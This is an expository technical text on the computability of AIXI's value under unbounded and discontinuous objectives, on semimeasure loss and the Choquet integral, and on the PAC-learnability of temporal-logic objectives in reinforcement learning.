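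No program can compute Ω to every accuracy we might request, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Suppose we want to know whether a certain 3-bit program halts, and we know that Ω is within 1/16 of 0.68. Then Ω lies between 0.6175 and 0.7425. We run all programs in parallel until those that have halted contribute more than 0.6175 to the sum. Any programs that halt later will add less than 0.125 in total. If our program hasn't halted by then, it never will, because halting would add 2⁻³ = 0.125. The same method works for programs of any length if we know Ω accurately enough.

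This result gives a single policy whose value no program can compute. It is stronger than the one Viteri and colleagues prove with their REVEAL action, which shows only that no single method works for every policy.

Waiting doesn't help either. If Ωₙ is the probability of a press by step n, the probability of a later press, given none by then, is (Ω − Ωₙ)/(1 − Ωₙ). We can calculate Ωₙ, so an agent that could compute this conditional probability could also compute Ω.

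An agent may still be able to choose well without knowing Ω. If it can press the button immediately, doing so is worth 1, and the random program cannot be worth more. But suppose the agent must choose between the random program and a lottery that presses the button with probability q. An agent that chose correctly for every fraction q could compute Ω by trying 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Since Ω is uncomputable, no computable agent can make all these choices correctly.

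### Ranking policies by rising bounds

Suppose a program has shown that policy A is worth at least 0.6 and policy B at least 0.4. We can't conclude that A is better, because B's bound may later rise to 0.9. To show that A is better, we need an upper bound on B's value that is below A's lower bound. Rising lower bounds don't provide one, but we can sometimes get one from other knowledge, for instance that B never presses after step 10.

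If the two values differ, the policy with the higher value will have the higher bound from some stage on, but we won't know when we have reached that stage. If the values are equal, which policy has the higher bound can keep changing forever. Let A press only at odd steps, with a probability of 1/2 of having pressed by step 1, 7/8 by step 3 and 31/32 by step 5. Let B press only at even steps, with probabilities of 3/4 by step 2 and 15/16 by step 4. If these patterns continue, both policies are worth 1, but which one has the higher bound changes at every step.

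We can avoid endless changes by ignoring small differences. For an objective approximable from below, consider finite plans, which specify what to do for a limited number of steps and then follow some default. We keep one plan as the favourite and replace it only when another plan's lower bound exceeds the favourite's by more than ε. Each replacement raises the favourite's bound by more than ε, and no bound can exceed 1, so if ε is 0.1, we replace the favourite at most nine times. The last favourite is within ε of the highest value that any policy can approach, because finite plans can come as close to that value as we like.

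So an ε-optimal plan is limit-computable here, even though the ranking may never settle. But no program can decide in general whether the last replacement has happened, so an agent that waits for certainty before acting may wait forever. If it acts on its current plan, it knows only that the plan is worth at least the lower bound found so far.

### Where the missing probability comes from

So far the agent has known its environment. AIXI does not, so it plans using a weighted mixture of hypotheses, with more weight on those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis's probabilities for the next observation should add up to 1, but a program meant to produce them may run forever without producing them all. As Wyeth and Hutter explain, no algorithm can filter out the programs that do this, so the mixture has to include them.

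The result is a semimeasure, a probability assignment whose total may shrink as histories grow. If ν(x) is the probability that the history begins with x, the probabilities of the possible next steps add up to at most ν(x). The shortfall,

L(x) = ν(x) − Σₐ ν(xa),

is the semimeasure loss at x, where xa is the history x followed by the step a. Suppose a hypothesis gives probability 1/2 to a history that begins with 0, 1/4 to one that begins with 1, and nothing else. The loss at the start is then 1/4.

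Wyeth and Hutter prove that we can always treat this shortfall as the probability that the history ends at x. Exactly one ordinary probability measure on finite and infinite histories together fits ν in this way. We then have to decide what an ended history is worth, which depends on what the missing probability means.

Lost probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions. It proves that, for an agent that maximises discounted rewards, losing probability is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. The agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although nobody specified one.

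This makes the choice of reward scale important. In ordinary problems, subtracting 1 from every reward changes no decisions. But suppose an agent can either live with a reward of 0.5 at every step or die immediately. With weights that add up to 1, living is worth 0.5 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −0.5 and dying is still worth 0, so it chooses death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are negative, assuming in both cases that some action has a value other than 0.

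They also show that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it will keep surviving, whatever the true danger, because it can only make observations while alive. Suppose it starts with equal belief in a safe world and a world with a 2% chance of death at each step. If it survives 100 steps, it will assign the dangerous world a probability of only about 12%. It may still correctly believe that some action it has never taken would kill it.

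The other interpretation is that the hypothesis has failed to make a prediction and the history continues in some unknown way. Wyeth and Hutter argue that this is at least as natural, and know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. On this view, a semimeasure ν stands for its core, the set of all ordinary probability measures that give each set of infinite histories at least as much probability as ν does. Informally, each measure in the core divides the probability missing at x, in any proportions, among the infinite histories that begin with x.

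### The Choquet integral

We now need one number from a whole set of possible expectations. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative objective u is

∮ u dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that ν guarantees to the set of infinite histories that score at least b. If ν is an ordinary probability measure, this formula gives the usual expected score.

For a semimeasure, it gives the worst case over the core. Suppose a hypothesis stops predicting after the finite history x. Its missing probability counts towards ν(u ≥ b) only if every continuation of x scores at least b. Adding up the contributions for all b multiplies that probability by the infimum of the continuations' scores. No measure in the core can make it contribute less. We can choose the worst continuation for each history separately, because the choice at one history doesn't restrict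 the choice at another.

Wyeth and Hutter use a "perilous" environment to illustrate the problem. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but there is a 1/2 chance that the environment ends before the agent receives it. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, so the highest possible total score is 2. An agent that always takes action 1 scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1.

An agent that always takes action 2 receives its t-th reward with probability 2⁻ᵗ, and the reward contributes 2 × 2⁻ᵗ to the score. If death pays 0, the policy's value is therefore

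2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3.

The Choquet integral gives the same answer if 0 is a possible reward. In the worst continuation, every later reward is 0. The agent is then guaranteed a score of at least 1 with probability 1/2, at least 1.5 with probability 1/4, at least 1.75 with probability 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each rise in the score by its probability gives 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 2/3. This is a case of Wyeth and Hutter's theorem that the two values are equal if there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative and one of them is 0.

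But in the perilous environment the only rewards are 1 and 2. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value of always taking action 2 is then higher than 2/3. If the missing probability may go to any sequence of these rewards, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent is then sure of at least 1, and receives an extra 1 for each reward of 2 before the predictions stop. This adds 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3, so the value is 4/3.

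| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent dies and receives nothing more | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case, if rewards can be 0, 1 or 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case, if rewards can be 1 or 2 | 1 | 4/3 |

The last row reverses the ranking. An agent that assumes the worst now prefers the dangerous action, because the worst continuation it considers gives a reward of 1 forever, and action 1 gives no more than that. Whether a pessimistic agent is cautious depends on which continuations its designers allow. Wyeth and Hutter concede that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance doesn't justify pessimism.

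### What Theorem 16 guarantees

The main advantage of the Choquet integral is that it preserves approximability from below. Theorem 16 in Wyeth and Hutter's paper concerns a non-negative objective u on infinite histories that is both continuous and approximable from below. It has two parts:

- If a program can approximate from below the probabilities that a policy and an environment together give to finite histories, then a program can approximate the policy's Choquet value from below.
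- If a program can approximate the environment's probabilities from below, then a program can approximate the highest Choquet value of any policy from below.

AIXI's mixture meets the condition in the second part. The theorem also covers some objectives that are continuous but not computable, such as the discounted sum whose weights depend on which programs halt.

The proof approximates the objective using the best floor for each finite history, and a program can approximate these floors from below. Suppose the program has so far found a floor of 0.2 for a history x and 0.5 for the longer history xa. It multiplies the rise of 0.3 by the probability it has found so far for xa and adds the result to a sum. No term in the sum is negative, and the floors and probabilities can only increase as the program runs, so it obtains rising lower bounds that converge to the Choquet value. For the second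 part, the program does this for more and more policies and keeps the highest bound found.

The theorem as stated doesn't apply to the button objective, which isn't continuous. But calculating the value of a single policy requires only that the floors rise to the true score on every infinite history, and they do for any objective that can be approximated from below. For the button, the Choquet value is the total probability of first-press histories, as it is in a known environment. A program can approximate this value from below even when the environment is AIXI's mixture.

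Continuity also ensures that a best policy exists. Without continuity, a program can still approximate the least upper bound on the policies' values from below.

Interpreting the missing probability as death can make a policy's value impossible to approximate from below. Suppose every reward is −1 and dying ends the losses. A program that has found a total probability of 0.4 for histories that reach step 10 may later find another 0.2. Each discovery adds an expected loss, so the program's estimates of the value fall as it runs. The value is then approximable from above but, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, typically not from below. Since further losses are always possible, death isn't the worst case, and the value under the death interpretation no longer equals the Choquet integral.

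To update its beliefs after a history x, an agent divides the probability of xa by the probability of x. Even if a program can approximate both from below, the estimated quotient can rise or fall, because raising the estimate for x lowers it. The updated probabilities are therefore only limit-computable in general. Wyeth and Hutter note that the agent can skip the division when choosing an action, since dividing all the values by the same number doesn't change their order.

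### How far AIXI is from computable

*On the Computability of AIXI* gives the most detailed account of how hard AIXI's choices are to compute. Leike and Hutter assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, and that the weights on future rewards have a finite sum and can be approximated from below. They require an ε-optimal policy to be within ε of the best value after every finite history, including those the policy would never produce. Without this requirement, a finite table of actions covering enough steps would suffice, and every finite table is computable.

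The table gives the proven levels. Δ⁰₁ means computable and Δ⁰₂ means limit-computable. A program needs two nested limits for Δ⁰₃ and three for Δ⁰₄.

| Agent | Best policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows an environment with no missing probability (weights computable) | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime, given as an input | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| AIXI with endless discounted rewards, counting every reward received | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
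| AIXI with endless discounted rewards, counting only histories that never end | Δ⁰₄ | Δ⁰₃ |

These are upper bounds on the difficulty. For the last row, Leike and Hutter also prove that, for some universal machines, even an ε-optimal policy is not limit-computable. For AIXI with every reward counted, they show that the best policy is not computable, which leaves open whether it is limit-computable.

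Ties are one source of difficulty. Suppose an agent can compute the value of each action to any accuracy. If two actions have different values, the agent will eventually find out which is better, but if the values are equal, it can never confirm this by computing more digits. This is why the best policy in the first row is only limit-computable, even though the agent can compute every value.

An agent can avoid this by accepting small losses. It switches actions only when another action's estimated value is higher by more than some tolerance. Because the estimates converge, it switches only finitely often, and its final choice is nearly as good as the best action. Leike and Hutter's proof uses the same tolerance at every step, which allows many small losses to add up to more than ε. Setting the tolerance to ε/2ᵗ at step t keeps the total loss within ε, and their result still holds.

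This argument relies on discounted rewards, because under the button objective an agent can follow a policy that conserves value at every step and still wait forever. Comparing finite plans, as described above, avoids this problem because each plan's lower bound counts only the presses that the plan brings about.

The other difficulty comes from Hutter's original definition of AIXI's value for an endless run, which counts rewards only in histories that never end. Leike and Hutter give an example in which this leads to a strange choice. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a reward of 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent that maximises expected rewards takes α, but AIXI under the original definition takes β, because α's history ends and its value is therefore 0.

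This definition is also harder to compute. For each m, a program can approximate from below the rewards from histories lasting at least m steps. But the result may fall as m grows, because more hypotheses stop making predictions. We therefore need one limit to find the result for each m and another to let m grow.

Leike and Hutter show that the second limit is sometimes unavoidable by building a mixture that includes the following environment. At certain points, the agent can choose a safe action, which gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step, or a risky one, which gives 1. After the risky action, the environment checks one more case of a mathematical claim at each step and stops making predictions if a case fails. The risky action is worth 1 if the claim is true in every case, and otherwise it is worth 0 under the original definition. An agent that always chose an action whose value is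 within 1/9 of the best would have to work out which claims are true, including claims that no program can decide even in the limit.

This construction no longer works if every reward counts. When the environment stops after a million steps, the agent keeps the rewards for those steps, and later steps have little weight, so the value barely depends on whether the claim fails at some extremely late step. Under this definition, each value is the quotient of two numbers that can be approximated from below. The value is therefore limit-computable, and so is an ε-optimal version of AIXI.

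No version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine we use. Suppose one were. We could then write an environment that simulates AIXI, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match the simulation, and gives a reward of 1 forever once they differ. AIXI's mixture includes this environment with some positive weight w. As AIXI keeps receiving 0, it learns to predict 0, and the value it expects from its own policy falls towards 0. But deviating from the simulation would be worth at least w, so AIXI would eventually deviate. This contradicts the assumption that the environment simulates AIXI correctly.

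### Several agents at once

The same kind of circularity arises when AIXI's environment contains other agents that plan as it does. If each agent simulates the others, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end. Each agent should give positive probability to what the others do, and its own best strategy should belong to the class of strategies that the others consider possible. Game theorists call the problem of finding beliefs that meet these conditions the grain of truth problem.

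Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that all the agents can consult. An agent gives it a program, which may toss coins and consult the oracle itself, and asks whether the program outputs a certain symbol with probability above p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely than not to be "a", then outputs "b" if the answer is yes and "a" if the answer is no. A reflective oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs "a" with probability exactly 1/2, and neither answer is wrong.

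If a program may run forever without output, a reflective oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so that their probabilities add up to 1. The agents then don't have to treat the missing probability as death or assume the worst. Different oracles can assign it differently, but the agents all use the same one.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and such an oracle can be used to construct limit-computable strategies for any number of players. In every computable game with discounted rewards, and for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of the best response to the others converges to 1. The players don't need to know the game in advance. They use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a time as if that hypothesis were true.

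Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also use reflective oracles, but their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. For example, an agent that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy can expect the copy to cooperate too. An agent's estimate of a policy's value therefore depends partly on what choosing that policy reveals about others.

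### A mixture without missing probability

A single agent may be able to avoid missing probability without an oracle. Wyeth (2026), in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, describes a limit-computable mixture of all computable probability measures on infinite sequences. Its probabilities always add up to 1. Wyeth worked out the algorithm with Aram Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter, and warns that the post has not been peer reviewed and may contain errors. An earlier paper by Hutter and Muchnik conjectured that no such algorithm exists.

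We can't list only the programs that compute proper measures, so Wyeth's algorithm turns every program into a proper measure. It queries the program for the probabilities of finite strings, one at a time and to increasing accuracy, and treats each output as a constraint. At stage k, it runs the program for at most k steps and stops early if an output conflicts with the others. It then uses a fixed rule to pick a probability measure that meets all the constraints so far.

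If the program computes a proper measure, the constraints narrow down to that measure. If the program gets stuck or produces inconsistent output, it adds no further constraints, and the chosen measure stops changing. The algorithm converges to a computable measure in both cases, although we may never know which case applies. The mixture gives each of these measures a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1.

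If the proof is correct, an agent based on a mixture like this wouldn't need a score for histories that end, and the two definitions of AIXI's value would agree. But the mixture's probabilities are only limit-computable, whereas the usual mixture's can be approximated from below. Computing the probability that the button is pressed by step t therefore takes one limit, and computing the probability that it is ever pressed takes a second limit, as t grows. The argument that gave rising lower bounds on the button's value no longer applies.

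Wyeth thinks losing lower bounds may not matter much for prediction, because both mixtures give only limit-computable probabilities once the agent has updated on its observations. Both also predict nearly as well in the long run as any computable predictor, but on some sequences the usual mixture predicts better than the new one.

### When there is no value to compute

All of this assumes that the expected score exists. If the objective is unbounded, it may not exist, and then neither an oracle nor a different definition for the missing probability can supply it. Under the conditions given earlier, De Blanc's divergence theorem shows how this happens for an agent that considers every computable environment.

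Each environment in the proof runs a short program that outputs an enormous number, then shows the agent observations that guarantee a score at least that high. These environments ignore what the agent does, so the problem affects every policy equally. More experience doesn't solve the problem, because de Blanc can choose environments that agree with everything the agent has observed so far. If the objective is unbounded both above and below, and a program can find histories that guarantee arbitrarily low scores, the expected score is undefined for every policy.

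De Blanc also considers alternatives to a bounded objective. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its objective could depend on something other than its observations. An uncomputable objective can also help. Suppose the objective scores a sequence of observations by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The score has no upper limit, but simple environments can't easily produce high scores. Under a computable policy, the score that program number i can produce grows only roughly as the logarithm of i. If that program has a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ, as in de Blanc's example of a prior, the expected score is finite.

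## Can an objective verified only in the limit be learned from finitely many samples?

In reinforcement learning, the agent usually starts without knowing how its environment responds to its actions, so it has to try actions, observe the results and eventually settle on a policy. If the objective is computable, we can say in advance how many tries are enough to find a good policy. But for the button objective, and for every other temporal-logic formula without a deadline, no number of tries guarantees one.

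### The learning problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The learner knows the possible states and actions but not these probabilities. At each step, it can take an action and see the next state, or reset to the initial state. After N samples, it must output a policy. A labelling function marks each state and action with the features used in the objective, such as "button pressed".

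An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, for every ε and δ, a learner can output an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ in every environment of this kind, using fewer than C(1/ε, 1/δ, |S|, |A|) samples, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues don't let C depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. They let C grow at any rate, although many definitions require it to be a polynomial.

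Resets make learning easier because a learner that falls into a trap can start again. The guarantee covers only the final policy, not any damage done during training.

### Continuous objectives

Yang and colleagues prove that every continuous objective is PAC-learnable, using the fact that for each accuracy one horizon H works for all histories.

The proof turns the problem into one that ends after H steps, with H chosen so that later events can change the score by at most ε/3. We then pick an arbitrary continuation, such as one state and action repeated forever, and score every history as if it continued that way after step H. The new score depends only on the first H steps and is within ε/3 of the original.

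Next, we treat every history of up to H steps as a separate state, pay nothing before step H, and pay the new score at step H. Algorithms with PAC guarantees already exist for finite reward problems like this, and we use one to get within ε/3 of the best value. The change of score can cost another ε/3 for the learned policy and ε/3 for the best policy, so the total loss is at most ε. (Yang and colleagues divide ε by two instead of three, which misses one of these losses but doesn't affect the theorem.)

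If the objective is computable, a program can also find H and calculate the score to give at step H, so the objective is learnable with bounded computation as well as bounded samples. A continuous but uncomputable objective, such as the discounted sum whose weights depend on which programs halt, is learnable with bounded samples if the learner can look up the scores, but not with bounded computation.

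The bound can be far too large to be useful. With 10 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 66 steps, there are more than 10¹⁰⁵ histories to treat as states.

### Reward machines

Yang and colleagues apply their theorem to three objectives whose learnability was unknown: the simple reward machines of Camacho and colleagues, an objective with two discount factors by Bozkurt and colleagues, and the geometric temporal logic of Littman and colleagues, in which operators such as "eventually" expire at random. The last two are discounted substitutes for temporal logic.

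A simple reward machine is a finite automaton that reads the labels of the states the agent visits and gives discounted rewards. In Yang and colleagues' example, some squares of a grid are labeled "fire" and another is labeled "goal". The machine starts in state u₁. When the agent reaches the goal, the machine gives a reward of 1 and moves to u₂. Suppose that it moves to u₃ if the agent touches fire first, and that it gives no more rewards after reaching u₂ or u₃. The agent then gets a reward only if it reaches the goal before touching fire. A reward based only on the current square couldn't express this, because it would be the same at the goal whether or not the agent had touched fire.

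With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 44 steps determine the score to within 0.01, because a machine that is still in u₁ at that point can add at most 0.9⁴⁴ to the score. The learner also doesn't need a separate state for each history, because the current square and the machine's state contain everything relevant. A grid of 100 squares needs only 300 combined states.

### A discontinuous objective that is easy to learn

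Continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give an example of a learnable objective that is discontinuous at one sequence, abaabaaab..., in which each run of a's is one longer than the last. The objective scores 0 on that sequence and 1 on every other.

They argue that every policy scores 1 in every finite environment. This isn't quite true under their own definitions, because a policy that remembers its whole history could produce the sequence if its actions control the labels. But a policy that looks only at the current state can't count the growing runs, so it produces this sequence with probability 0. The learner can output any such policy without taking any samples.

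### Two actions and a rare event

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) showed that a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning it has a deadline. "Pressed within the first 100 steps" is finitary, unlike "pressed at some time", "the lamp never fails", "pressed exactly once" and "pressed infinitely often".

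A temporal formula is therefore learnable exactly when its score is computable. This theorem uses a definition that requires C to be a polynomial, but the counterexample behind it rules out any finite C.

In the counterexample, the agent starts in a waiting state and has two actions. In world 1, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p at each step, and action 2 leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In world 2, the two actions are swapped. The agent can't leave the goal or the trap, and the objective is to eventually reach the goal. An agent that always chooses the correct action reaches the goal with probability 1, however small p is.

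Any policy's values in the two worlds add up to 1. Whatever the agent does, it leaves the waiting state with probability p per step, and the action it takes at that moment leads to the goal in exactly one of the worlds. Suppose p is one in a million, and the agent takes action 1 for a million steps and action 2 from then on. It reaches the goal with probability 0.632 in world 1 and 0.368 in world 2. If ε is less than 1/2, no policy is ε-optimal in both worlds.

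Until the learner sees the agent leave the waiting state, its data are equally likely in both worlds. Its chances of outputting a good policy in the two worlds then add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them the chance is at most 1/2. The probability that N samples show no transition out of the waiting state is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the chance of failure below δ in both worlds, the learner therefore needs

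N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

The table applies this to a learner that has to succeed with probability 0.9.

| p | Chance that 10,000 steps show any transition | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | over 99.99% | about 1,600 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 63% | about 16,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.5% | about 160,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1% | about 1.6 million |

All these environments have three states and two actions, so C would have to be the same for all of them. But any fixed budget is too small when p is small enough. Yang and colleagues prove the bound even for a learner that can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

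They also ran published learning algorithms on this pair of worlds, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. For each p, the success rate rose towards 1 as the number of samples grew, but the number needed for 90% success increased sharply as p fell. Someone who doesn't know p can't tell how close the learner is to that rate.

Sampling until a transition occurs, instead of fixing N in advance, works for these two worlds but not in general. Suppose action 1 soon leads to the goal or the trap with equal probability, and action 2 has done nothing so far. If action 2 never does anything, the best possible value is 1/2, and the learner should stop and recommend action 1. If action 2 leads to the goal with a tiny probability per step, the best value is 1. Any learner that eventually stops in the first case will stop too early in the second if that probability is small enough.

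### Other formulas without a deadline

The same construction works for every formula that isn't finitary. For each one, the proof uses a history that ends by repeating a pattern forever, and whose score would change if a certain other continuation began after any number of repetitions. For "pressed exactly once", one such history has a press at step 1 and none afterwards. Its score is 1, but a second press at any later time would make it 0. In the corresponding worlds, the agent has already pressed once. One action locks the button with probability p per step, and the other causes a second press with probability p. Satisfying the formula then requires reaching the lock, which is the same problem as reaching the goal.

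A finite automaton can check any temporal formula. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that every formula without a deadline is discontinuous at some repeating history. The objective that scores 0 only on abaabaaab... is discontinuous at that history, which never repeats, so their construction doesn't apply to it.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm works for all safety objectives, such as "the lamp never fails". They attribute this to a lack of robustness. An objective is robust if a policy that is best in a slightly inaccurate model of the environment is always close to best in the real one.

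A lamp that can't fail scores 1. A lamp with a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step will eventually fail with probability 1, so its expected score is 0. A tiny error in the estimated failure rate can therefore change a policy's value from 1 to 0. If the agent instead receives a reward for each step the lamp burns, with a discount factor of 0.99 and weights that add up to 1, the same error changes the value only from 1 to about 0.9999.

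### What restores a guarantee

A learner can have a guarantee if it knows how rare the relevant events can be. Brázdil and colleagues' 2014 algorithm takes the smallest nonzero transition probability as an input. If the learner in the two-action example knows that p is at least one in a million, it can try one action about 4.6 million times and have a 99% chance of seeing a transition. One transition is enough to identify the world.

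*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a time instead of a probability. Under a policy that looks only at the current state, a run in a finite environment eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest number of steps in which the run visits every state of such a group twice with probability at least 1 − ε. The environment's ε-recurrence time, T, is the largest value over all these policies. In the two-action example, with p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.05, T is about 3 million.

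Their algorithm builds a model of the environment from its samples. In the model, any action tried fewer than k times in a state leads straight to success. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for the model, follows it for T steps from the initial state and updates the model. Because the model overestimates little-tested actions, the agent keeps trying them. The algorithm stops when its current policy can reach only well-tested states and actions within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy is within 6ε of the best. The number of samples needed is polynomial in |S|, |A|, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

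Perez and colleagues tested their program on a small grid where the agent had to visit two squares infinitely often while avoiding a trap. With 12 combined states, 4 actions, T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula gives k as about 71 million. The program took about 40 minutes, and they never saw it return a suboptimal policy, so they suspect that k is larger than necessary. For the two-action example with T = 3 million, the same formula gives k as about 8 × 10¹⁶, although a few million samples would be enough.

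Someone who knows only the smallest transition probability can calculate an upper bound on T, but the bound has to allow for environments in which several rare transitions must occur in a row. For the two-action example, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁹ steps instead of 3 million.

Knowing which transitions are possible, without their probabilities, sometimes helps. In the two-action example, it solves the problem immediately because the learner can see which action may lead to the goal. But suppose each action can lead to either the goal or the trap. In one world, action 1 leads to the goal with probability 2p and to the trap with probability p, while action 2 leads to the goal with probability p and to the trap with probability 2p. In the other world, the actions are swapped. Both worlds allow the same transitions, so the learner again needs a number of samples that depends on p. An algorithm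 by Fu and Topcu uses knowledge of the possible transitions, but its guarantee also depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state.

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a PAC algorithm for reaching a goal in any finite Markov decision process using what it calls "limited information". The negative theorem implies that this information must somehow limit how rare the important transitions can be.

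A learner can also report how good a guarantee it has achieved. Ashok and colleagues' algorithm works within a time budget and returns a policy with an ε. Yang and colleagues point out that this ε can be 1, which makes the guarantee empty.

### Learning in the limit

We can also drop the bound on the number of samples. Alur and colleagues say that a learner converges in the limit if it outputs a new policy after each step and, with probability 1, the values of these policies converge to the best possible value. In the two-action example, the learner can keep trying both actions and output its current best guess. The first transition will occur with probability 1, and after it the guess is correct and never changes. As with a limit-computable score, no one can say in advance when this will happen.

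Alur and colleagues left open whether this is possible for all temporal formulas. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved that it is. Their result covers every ω-regular objective, meaning every yes-or-no objective that a finite automaton can check on infinite histories.

These include "pressed infinitely often", which isn't even limit-computable. The two results are compatible because the learner only needs a good policy for a finite environment, not a way to score arbitrary histories. Whether a policy presses infinitely often in that environment depends on which states and actions it keeps repeating. The learner can work this out from its increasingly accurate estimates of the transition probabilities.

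Le and colleagues translate each objective into a long-run average reward. In their example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A reward that depends only on the latest move can't express this, because a car that visits the station once and then repeats some other move forever gets the same long-run average as a car that makes only that other move and never visits. A reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, works. It gives a reward of 1 at every step while the count is exactly one, so the long-run average is 1 if the car visits exactly once and 0 otherwise.

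The objective "pressed infinitely often" is harder. Suppose each press earns a reward of 1. A policy that is certain to press once every 1,000 steps has an average reward of 0.001, while one with a 50% chance of pressing at every step and a 50% chance of never pressing has an expected average of 0.5. The first satisfies the objective with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5, so average reward ranks them in the wrong order. Alur and colleagues prove that any reward machine that takes only the labels as input will rank policies wrongly in some environment.

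Le and colleagues avoid this by also giving the machine the environment's states and the agent's actions as input. The simpler version of their construction assumes we know which transitions are possible. We can then identify sets of states in which the agent can satisfy the objective by taking a fixed action in each state. The machine rewards the agent for committing to such a set, so the average reward is 1 however rare the presses are.

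Their algorithm approximately solves a sequence of discounted problems to maximise the average. They prove that it converges however the environment's states are connected, but they don't bound how long it takes to reach a good policy. The negative theorem rules out any such bound that works for all environments of a given size.

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) measures progress by regret, which is how far the learner's probability of satisfying the formula falls short of the best achievable, summed over episodes. A learner is regret-free if its average regret per episode approaches zero, and we could stop it once that average is below ε. But the two-action example shows that the number of samples this takes can't be bounded using only ε, δ and the size of the environment.

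A learner can also plan around the uncertainty that remains after finitely many samples. If it knows only that the transition probabilities lie in certain ranges, it can look for the policy with the best worst-case value. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) studies this kind of problem, including cases where the agent can't fully observe the state. It notes that earlier work on fully observed environments either restricted the form of the uncertainty, for example to intervals, or addressed only whether the agent can satisfy the objective with probability 1 or arbitrarily close to it. Such planning can't replace missing data. If the samples leave both worlds of the two-action example possible, the highest value the agent can guarantee is 1/2, which it gets by tossing a coin at the start and using the chosen action forever.

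## Can a discount or a deadline take the place of the original objective?

No fixed number of samples is enough to learn the objective "the goal is reached at some time", so designers usually train agents on a computable substitute. One substitute gives a reward of γᵀ when the agent first reaches the goal at step T, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Another gives a reward of 1 if the agent reaches the goal by step N. Both give zero reward if it never does.

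On every history, the discounted score approaches the original score as γ tends to 1, and the deadline score does so as N grows. A history that reaches the goal at step 500 scores 0.007 with γ = 0.99, 0.61 with γ = 0.999 and 0.995 with γ = 0.99999. But for each γ, some histories reach the goal so late that they still score almost 0. Other computable substitutes have the same problem, because if they approached the original score at the same rate on all histories, the original would be continuous, and it isn't.

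### Two routes

Suppose the agent has to choose between two routes. The quick one reaches the goal at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it. The slow one is certain to reach it at step 100. Under the original objective the slow route is better, because it reaches the goal with probability 1 rather than 0.9.

The discounted agent compares γ¹⁰⁰ with 0.9γ. It takes the slow route only if γ⁹⁹ is greater than 0.9, so γ must exceed about 0.9989. If we choose γ = 0.999 to be safe, the agent will still reject a slow route of 107 steps. The table shows the longest slow route the agent will take, for the quick route above and for a much worse one.

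| γ | Quick route succeeds with probability 0.9 | Quick route succeeds with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11 steps | 459 steps |
| 0.999 | 106 steps | 4,603 steps |
| 0.9999 | 1,054 steps | 46,050 steps |
| 0.99999 | 10,536 steps | 460,515 steps |

In the last column, if the slow route is slightly longer, the agent gives up certain success for a 1% chance of it. So for any γ chosen in advance, the loss can be arbitrarily close to 1.

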